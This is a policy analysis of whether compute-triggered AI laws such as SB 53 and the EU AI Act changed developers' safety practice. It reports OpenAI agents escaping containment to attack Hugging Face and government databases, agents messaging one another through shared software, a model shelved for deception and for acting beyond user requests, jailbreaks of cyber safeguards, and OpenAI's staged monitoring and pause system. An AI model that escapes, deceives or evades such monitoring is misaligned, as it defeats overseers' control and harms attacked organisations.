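- OpenAI endangered the public. Its agents attacked other targets besides Hugging Face, including foreign government databases that held sensitive health information.
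- OpenAI obstructed the investigation. It answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of "a few dozen" messages to outsiders.

California says that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it refused to describe all of the incidents. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) also reports this dispute over access. If the state is right, it learned more about losses of control from a few months of investigation than from SB 53's incident reports, which did not cover the Hugging Face attack.

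According to Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI*, OpenAI responds that it has published technical reports, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It did publish a technical report on the attack, but that does not settle whether its earlier assurances were true. No court has ruled on the state's allegations.

### Whether the suit enforces SB 53

The complaint's caption cites California's unfair-competition law and a public-nuisance statute. Neither the caption nor the opening pages mention SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could still play a part in the case, because the unfair-competition law covers "unlawful" business practices and so lets the state base a claim on a breach of another statute. The state is not publicly known to have sought a penalty under SB 53's own penalty clause, in this case or any other.

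Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and breaking its own policies. SB 53 forbids a large developer to mislead the public about catastrophic risk or to depart from its own framework, so to use it he would probably have to show that the false statements concerned catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly, or that the broken policies were part of the framework the law requires. Under the older laws he doesn't need to show either.

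The older laws also offer a stronger remedy. SB 53's penalty clause provides for fines, while Bonta is using the older laws to seek an injunction and abatement, which are court orders to stop the harmful conduct and remove the danger. A judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests its models.

The unfair-competition law caps civil penalties at $2,500 per violation, but California courts have sometimes counted each misled customer or each misleading message as a separate violation. If a court counted 100,000 violations, the maximum penalty would be $250 million, or 250 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53.

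The suit is weak evidence that a compute-triggered duty was enforceable in practice, because Bonta could have brought much the same suit if SB 53 had never passed. SB 53 may still have helped him indirectly, because it requires companies to publish promises that an attorney general can compare with their conduct. OpenAI published its legal framework six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

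A company might also comply slowly with a state law if it expects Congress to override the law. Such federal pre-emption was a serious possibility throughout the period. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1.

Supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill, but the final version did not include a ban. In December President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened some states' broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 took effect as planned three weeks later.

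Despite the threat, New York completed its law in March 2026 and Illinois passed one in July. In November, Newsom's administration was proposing to widen SB 53. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in that month's midterm elections, partly over concerns about AI and data centres, according to Uuk's summary of the Financial Times. Their majorities may make it harder to pass a federal law that cancels the states' rules without replacing them, though some Democrats may accept a stricter federal standard instead.

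Little evidence suggests that companies waited for Congress. Anthropic published its compliance framework eight days after Trump signed the order. Waiting would have been risky, since SB 53's penalties would begin on 1 January unless a court or Congress stopped them. Much of the work would also have been useful in Europe, whatever Congress did.

New York and Illinois could not enforce their laws in 2026 because the laws take effect on 1 January 2027. We can therefore infer little from that date about whether companies resisted the laws or prepared for them. A company that already met California's duties had only a few more requirements to prepare for, such as New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports.

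### How large the penalties are

Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in a securities filing. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is about 0.006% of that, or less than eight minutes of revenue. Even if the same conduct led to a maximum first penalty in California, New York and Illinois, the $3 million total would be about 23 minutes of revenue.

The maximum European fine is much larger, at 3% of annual revenue. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take in $68 billion a year, so the maximum would be about $2 billion, or eleven days of revenue.

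| Penalty | Maximum | Time Anthropic needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| One violation of SB 53 | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| One first violation in each of the three states | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| EU fine on annualised revenue | About $2 billion | 11 days |

The maximum European fine also depends on when it is imposed, because the Act bases the 3% on turnover in the preceding financial year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, or $5.6 billion annualised. On that rough basis, a fine imposed in 2026 could have been at most about $170 million. A fine imposed in 2027 would be based on 2026 turnover and could be many times larger, so a slow investigation raises the maximum for a company growing this fast.

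A company deciding whether to delay a release would also consider how likely a fine is. Suppose a week of extra testing would cost Anthropic a tenth of that week's revenue, or about $130 million. If Anthropic cared only about money and skipping the tests risked the full $2 billion fine, the delay would be worthwhile once the chance of that fine exceeded about 6%. SB 53's penalties would justify the same delay only if Anthropic expected about 130 separate violations, each certain to bring the maximum penalty.

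These calculations assume maximum penalties, which regulators rarely impose at first. The Commission must consider how serious a breach was and how long it lasted, and SB 53 ties the penalty to severity. A first fine would probably be much smaller than $2 billion, so the chance of being fined would have to be higher to have the same effect.

Penalties that grow with time would press a company harder to correct a breach quickly. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that a federal bill introduced in September by Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A violation that lasted a year could cost about $91 million, which is far more than SB 53's maximum for one violation but only half a day of Anthropic's revenue.

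### Do duties need enforcement to work?

If companies considered only money, duties without enforcement should change very little. A company in the EU risked no AI Act fine in the first year, and a company in California risked a fine worth a few minutes of its revenue. On that view, companies would comply only where it was cheap.

A company might still comply early for several reasons. Writing a framework, training staff and setting up reporting take time, so a company that wants to be ready when fines begin has to start earlier. The law firm Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* predicted action by Bonta's office and advised AI companies to start planning for compliance soon. A company can also lose customers over a proven violation. If a ruling against Anthropic reduced its sales by 0.1% for a year, it would lose $68 million, or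 68 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation.

The dates of the frameworks support the view that developers complied early. Google added manipulation to its framework in September 2025, more than ten months before the Commission could fine anyone. Anthropic and OpenAI also published their compliance documents before any regulator had punished anyone, but OpenAI published later and may have treated the start of European fines as its deadline.

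The incident reports don't fit the financial view neatly. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, apparently before fines were possible. After fines became possible, it was slow or unclear about the wiki in Graz and had filed no formal report on RubyGems by mid-September. If fines were the main reason to report, OpenAI should have reported more readily once they were possible. But three incidents are too few to settle this, and Hugging Face had already made the attack public.

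Early compliance was weakest where it would have been most burdensome. OpenAI kept running powerful agents in test environments that failed to contain them. It resumed the tests in July after repairs, less than a month before the EU's enforcement powers began. The AI Act's research exemption may have covered those tests, and SB 53 set no minimum standard for them, so the prospect of enforcement is unlikely to have changed how OpenAI ran them.

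The financial view therefore explains the limits of early compliance better than it explains the paperwork. Companies published documents well before anyone could fine them, because the documents were fairly cheap to produce and outsiders would have noticed if they were missing. A secure test environment is expensive and hard for outsiders to inspect, and SB 53's penalties are too small to justify the expense. The Commission's fines are large enough to matter, but only if it can show that its rules apply to work inside the laboratory.

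## Whether other causes explain the changes

Developers had reasons other than the laws to change their safety practice in 2025 and 2026. Several had promised safety frameworks at an international summit, OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, and the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. A change is good evidence that the laws had an effect only if the laws explain it better than these other causes do.

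One test is to compare developers to which the laws applied differently. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are less useful for this comparison because they had safety frameworks before any duty applied. The laws may have mattered more to companies that started later and had more left to do.

### Developers that started later

| Developer | EU Code of Practice | First published framework | Best explanation of the timing |
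|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Declined | February 2025 | Seoul commitments |
| Microsoft | Signed | February 2025 | Seoul commitments |
| Amazon | Signed | February 2025 | Seoul commitments |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only | Draft in February 2025, final version in August 2025 | Seoul for the draft, probably the EU duties for the final version |
| Mistral | Signed | No full framework by June 2026 | Neither Seoul nor the EU duties produced one |
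| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Not signed | None by June 2026 | Seoul did not produce one |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek | Not signed | None by June 2026 | Neither had signed at Seoul |

Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published safety frameworks in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, which was the deadline they had accepted in Seoul nine months earlier. The EU duties did not take effect until six months later, and Newsom did not sign SB 53 until that September. The Seoul deadline probably explains the timing, since four companies are unlikely to have chosen the same month by chance. However, the companies knew that the AI Act was coming, which may have made the Seoul promise easier to accept.

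OpenAI, which already had a framework, also treated the summit as a deadline. Three days before the summit opened, the company reported on its earlier promises in its *Paris Summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) and said it was revising its Preparedness Framework. It published the revision that April.

Mistral and Z.ai had signed the same summit commitments, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence collected until 3 June, recommended that both publish a full framework. There was no penalty for breaking the commitments, and neither company appears to have suffered much for missing the deadline.

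Mistral does not fit well with the view that the laws had the most effect on slower developers. It is based in France, it signed the Code, and Epoch AI lists it among the developers with a model above the EU's compute threshold. Yet after ten months of European duties, it had made less public than Amazon had under the Seoul promise. Mistral's older models have until August 2027 to comply, however, and it may have sent the AI Office a framework that outsiders cannot see.

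xAI's final framework fits a legal date better. It came out in August 2025, the month the EU duties began and shortly after xAI signed the Code's safety chapter. xAI had said in February that it would finish the document within three months, so it was already late, and critics were also complaining about the missing model card for Grok 4. These pressures explain why xAI owed the public a framework. The European date explains better why it delivered one in August.

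*How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act* reports that Meta refused to sign the Code, saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". The AI Act still applied to Meta.

Meta may be the best example of a slower developer that changed its practice because of the laws. Its first framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. By June 2026 it had added provisions on loss of control, and the Future of Life Institute credited it with explaining in more detail how it identifies risks and models threats. The Code calls for all of this. The Seoul deadline had passed more than a year earlier, and Meta did not disclose its own agents' breakout until late July, after these changes. Meta's models had also become more capable, which could have prompted a fuller framework without any law, but the approaching legal deadlines are the more likely cause.

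### What repeated ratings show

The Future of Life Institute has graded AI companies four times since late 2024. For the July 2026 edition, seven reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. They used public documents and a voluntary company survey. Each reviewer decided how to weigh the evidence and gave letter grades, which the institute averaged.

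The table gives the overall grades. The July 2026 column includes the average score from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), on a scale where C is 2.0 and B is 3.0.

| Developer | Late 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ (1.32) |
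| Z.ai | D | F | D | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not rated | Not rated | D- | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- | D | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | Not rated | F | D | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | F (0.33) |

In the first edition of the Future of Life Institute's safety assessment, Anthropic got the best grade, a C, and Meta failed, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes IEEE Spectrum. Most of the improvement in grades since then came by July 2025, before any European duty applied. OpenAI and Meta each rose two steps between the first edition and July 2025, a period that included the Paris summit.

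The EU duties began between the second and third editions. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each rose by one step, while Z.ai and DeepSeek, which had not signed the Code or published a framework, each rose by two. The law therefore probably does not explain the general rise.

SB 53 took effect about four weeks after the December edition, which Kulp (2025) covered for Fortune in *It's 'kind of jarring'*. By July 2026, among the five American developers, Meta had improved, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had stayed level, and OpenAI and xAI had fallen. Of the three Chinese companies, one had stayed level and two had fallen. If the law had clearly raised standards, the American developers should have improved relative to the Chinese ones, but only one of the five improved at all.

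Small changes in the grades mean little. Meta reached a D+ by 0.02 points, and OpenAI missed a C+ by the same margin. If one of the seven reviewers had graded Meta one step lower in every area, its average would have fallen by about 0.04 and its grade would have stayed at D. xAI's fall is harder to dismiss, because a D requires at least 1.0 on the institute's scale and xAI therefore lost at least 0.35 points in seven months.

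The index also measures many things that no compute-triggered law covers. Only four of its 37 indicators concern safety frameworks, while nine concern current harms. Reviewers criticised several companies for their military work. If a company improved its testing because of SB 53, it could lose as many points over a defence contract as it gained for the testing.

Grades on frameworks alone would be a better test. In July 2026 these were B- for Anthropic, C+ for OpenAI, C for Google DeepMind, C- for Meta, D for xAI and F for Mistral. Meta was only one step behind Google DeepMind, which had published its first framework nine months before Meta did. But even these grades cover more than company documents. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had no published framework, yet each received a D-, mostly because the reviewers gave credit for Chinese regulation.

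Some of the index's weaknesses could exaggerate the effect of the laws. SB 53 requires companies to publish information about their safety practices, and the reviewers rely heavily on what companies publish, so a company can score higher by disclosing practices it already had. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely models perform in use. The reviewers are also not all neutral about legislation, since one of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53.

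The evidence cut-off, by contrast, could make the index understate the duties' effect. It came two months before the Commission gained the power to fine anyone, so the index could have missed a late rush to comply. The cut-off also came before the July attack. The institute does not rate Microsoft or Amazon, so there is no repeated measure of these two large developers, both of which signed the Code.

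On this evidence, the laws changed practice more at Meta, a slower developer, than at the leaders. They did not have the same effect at xAI, whose framework, in the institute's judgement, still had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about release. Mistral has only one grade, so it is not possible to tell whether it improved.

Competition may be hiding part of the laws' effect. The reviewers found that Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this to mean that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with something durable. If the laws raised standards while competition lowered them, grades could stay flat.

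### OpenAI's controls after the July attack

In the weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI changed more about how it trains and tests models than it is known to have changed in response to any compute-triggered duty. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, attributes the changes to the attack and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework.

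Right after the attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed each workload before restarting it. For two weeks, the company paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tried smaller ones. A significant number of Astra workloads were still paused in mid-August.

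OpenAI also separated its test environments more strictly, so that a break-in at one point would not by itself let an agent reach the internet or other internal networks. It removed shared services that might be vulnerable, which addressed a problem that had already occurred, since agents had been leaving one another messages in shared internal software that spring.

Its new monitoring system works in stages:

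1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces.
2. If a detector finds something suspicious, automated investigators examine the model's actions and any available reasoning for signs of theft, sabotage or unauthorised access.
3. The system aims to alert staff within 30 minutes.
4. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed an important security boundary, and staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

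OpenAI could therefore stop an attack about an hour after the system first detected it, whereas in July its agents had been active for two and a half days. OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company admitted it had never monitored the model that escaped.

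The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the activity it covers. If OpenAI spent $100 million on that activity, the monitoring would cost about $20 million, or twenty times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation. So California's fines do not explain the expense. European fines might explain it, but OpenAI began restricting its research clusters in July, before the Commission could impose any.

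OpenAI's own framework probably contributed to the changes. The agents in the July attack worked alone for days. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), this would seem to meet the condition of long-range autonomy that the company had relied on in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level, which calls for stronger safeguards. The framework is voluntary, and its rules depend on what a model can do, regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

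Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to replace its Preparedness Framework with a version that covers safeguards during training as well as deployment. By 28 September, OpenAI had gone further, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It had early guidelines but was still working on a framework to formalise them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, organises the company's safeguards by stage, beginning with the containment of models during research.

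One disputed report describes a change in the other direction. The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among other teams. OpenAI denies disbanding it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

### The model OpenAI did not release

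OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Reuters also reported the decision, citing the Wall Street Journal. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back.

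The public record contains no earlier case in which a test result so clearly stopped a product. Outside testers had defeated GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards in February, and OpenAI had released it anyway. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gave the company credit but called the decision "seemingly unilateral" and objected that a private company should not be the one to make it.

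SB 53 did not require OpenAI to shelve the model. The EU Code's rule on acceptable risk may have influenced the decision, but OpenAI cited its own standards, which companies can set for themselves under the Code.

The timing also makes the laws a weaker explanation. OpenAI made the decision two months after an embarrassing attack, and California's attorney general subpoenaed the company at about the same time. Releasing a model with a known tendency to deceive would have been very hard to defend, whatever the compute laws required. Mowshowitz recorded that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the company lost about a month.

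### Federal action without a compute threshold

The Commerce Department had more immediate power over a release than any regulator acting under a compute-triggered law. On 12 June it sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a company that it needs an export licence for a specific product. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Graylin and Rosenwasser write in Lawfare that the department cited a possible jailbreak of the models' cyber safeguards.

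Anthropic could not tell which of its users were American, so it withdrew both models worldwide. The government let a small group of vetted users back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Users lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days, while SB 53 is not known to have delayed any model.

The order was also much less predictable than a statute. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it arbitrary because it apparently followed a jailbreak report from Amazon and rested on no formal test or agreed threshold. Lawfare noted that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models, which made the order look to some like part of a campaign against Anthropic. An essay in the Harvard Law Review questions whether the department could treat access to a model as an export.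 Anthropic cooperated and did not test that question in court.

On the day the government partly relented, OpenAI confirmed that it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes the restriction to pressure from the administration.

An executive order that June had set up a supposedly voluntary version of the same review. Developers can give the government up to 30 days with a new model before trusted partners receive it. According to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, the government uses classified benchmarks to decide which models are covered. Coverage therefore depends on a model's ability, not its training compute. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, but the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a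 De Facto Licensing System* describes it as "voluntary" in name only, which is a reasonable reading after what happened to Anthropic. The administration has not published the resulting framework, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) lists which models it covers among the things outsiders still do not know.

These actions changed who could use a model and when. Nobody has shown that they changed how developers test for danger, although a company that expects officials to examine its next model has good reason to look for jailbreaks before they do.

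The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has so far had a less visible effect. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design, according to Axios. Neither company is publicly known to have changed anything yet because of the subpoenas.

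Anthropic's planned share sale may already have improved its disclosures. Companies that sell shares to the public can be liable for misleading investors about important risks. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research, because of what it expected from future models. In August it had told the public only that the speed-up was still less than twofold. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applied on both dates, so it does not explain the difference. The main alternative explanation is METR's critical review, published five days before the filing.

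### What companies say the laws changed

OpenAI and Anthropic both describe the laws as having a modest role in their safety practices. OpenAI says its Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices "align with emerging legal requirements" and refers to internal practices that go further. Anthropic made a similar claim when it endorsed SB 53.

Such statements are likely to understate or overstate a law's effect, depending on what the company wanted. A company that supports a bill benefits from saying it already complies, because this makes the company look responsible and the bill look practical. It will therefore tend to understate how much the law changed. An opponent benefits from describing the same duty as a heavy burden. Meta's attack on the EU Code is an example, as is the request by 44 chief executives of European companies for a two-year delay to the AI Act's rules on general-purpose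 models.

OpenAI's statements are especially hard to use as evidence because its position changed. Between its late support for SB 53 and its request to strengthen the law, it backed stronger laws in New York and Illinois. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urged governments to set safety and security requirements across the industry and cited the July attack as the reason. OpenAI's praise for California's law also serves its campaign for what it calls "reverse federalism", in which compatible state laws eventually become a national standard.

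The Next Web reports that Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, pointed out that some of the companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier. It also quotes a Google DeepMind employee who doubted that voluntary restraint would spread beyond the leading companies: "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?"

Admissions against a company's interest deserve more weight. OpenAI conceded in August that its monitoring had gaps and that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. A Business Insider writer suggested, more cynically, that OpenAI could advertise how frighteningly capable its models were and then take credit for slowing them down. Even so, OpenAI did not credit any law in its August account. Three days later it asked California to strengthen SB 53, so it had an obvious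 reason to say so if the law had helped.

### Which changes the laws explain best

| Change | Best explanation | Case for a compute-triggered law |
|---|---|---|
| First frameworks at Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, and xAI's draft | Seoul commitments | Weak |
| xAI's final framework | EU duties, with its own missed deadline | Moderate |
| Meta's fuller framework | European and California deadlines | Moderate |
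| Separate compliance documents at Anthropic and OpenAI | SB 53 and the EU Code | Strong |
| Manipulation back in an OpenAI framework | EU Code | Strong |
| OpenAI's stricter isolation and monitoring | July attack and Astra's cyber ability | Weak |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's alignment tests, after the attack | Weak |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and limited release of GPT-5.6 | Federal pressure | None |
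| Weaker pledges to pause | Competition | None |

The laws are the best explanation for the written changes, particularly where a document follows the wording of a statute or the Code and no other cause accounts for it. They are also the most likely reason for filings to a recipient designated by law, such as OpenAI's report to the AI Office on the Hugging Face attack. When developers paused training, withheld a model or restricted who could use it, they did so after an incident, a bad test result or a direct government demand.

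The table may understate how much the laws influenced work inside the laboratories. A phrase copied from the Code is easy to trace, but if a safety team won an argument about a test by pointing to the coming fines, it would probably leave no public sign. For the largest changes of 2026, though, other causes already explain the timing well, so any influence from the laws would be in addition to those causes.
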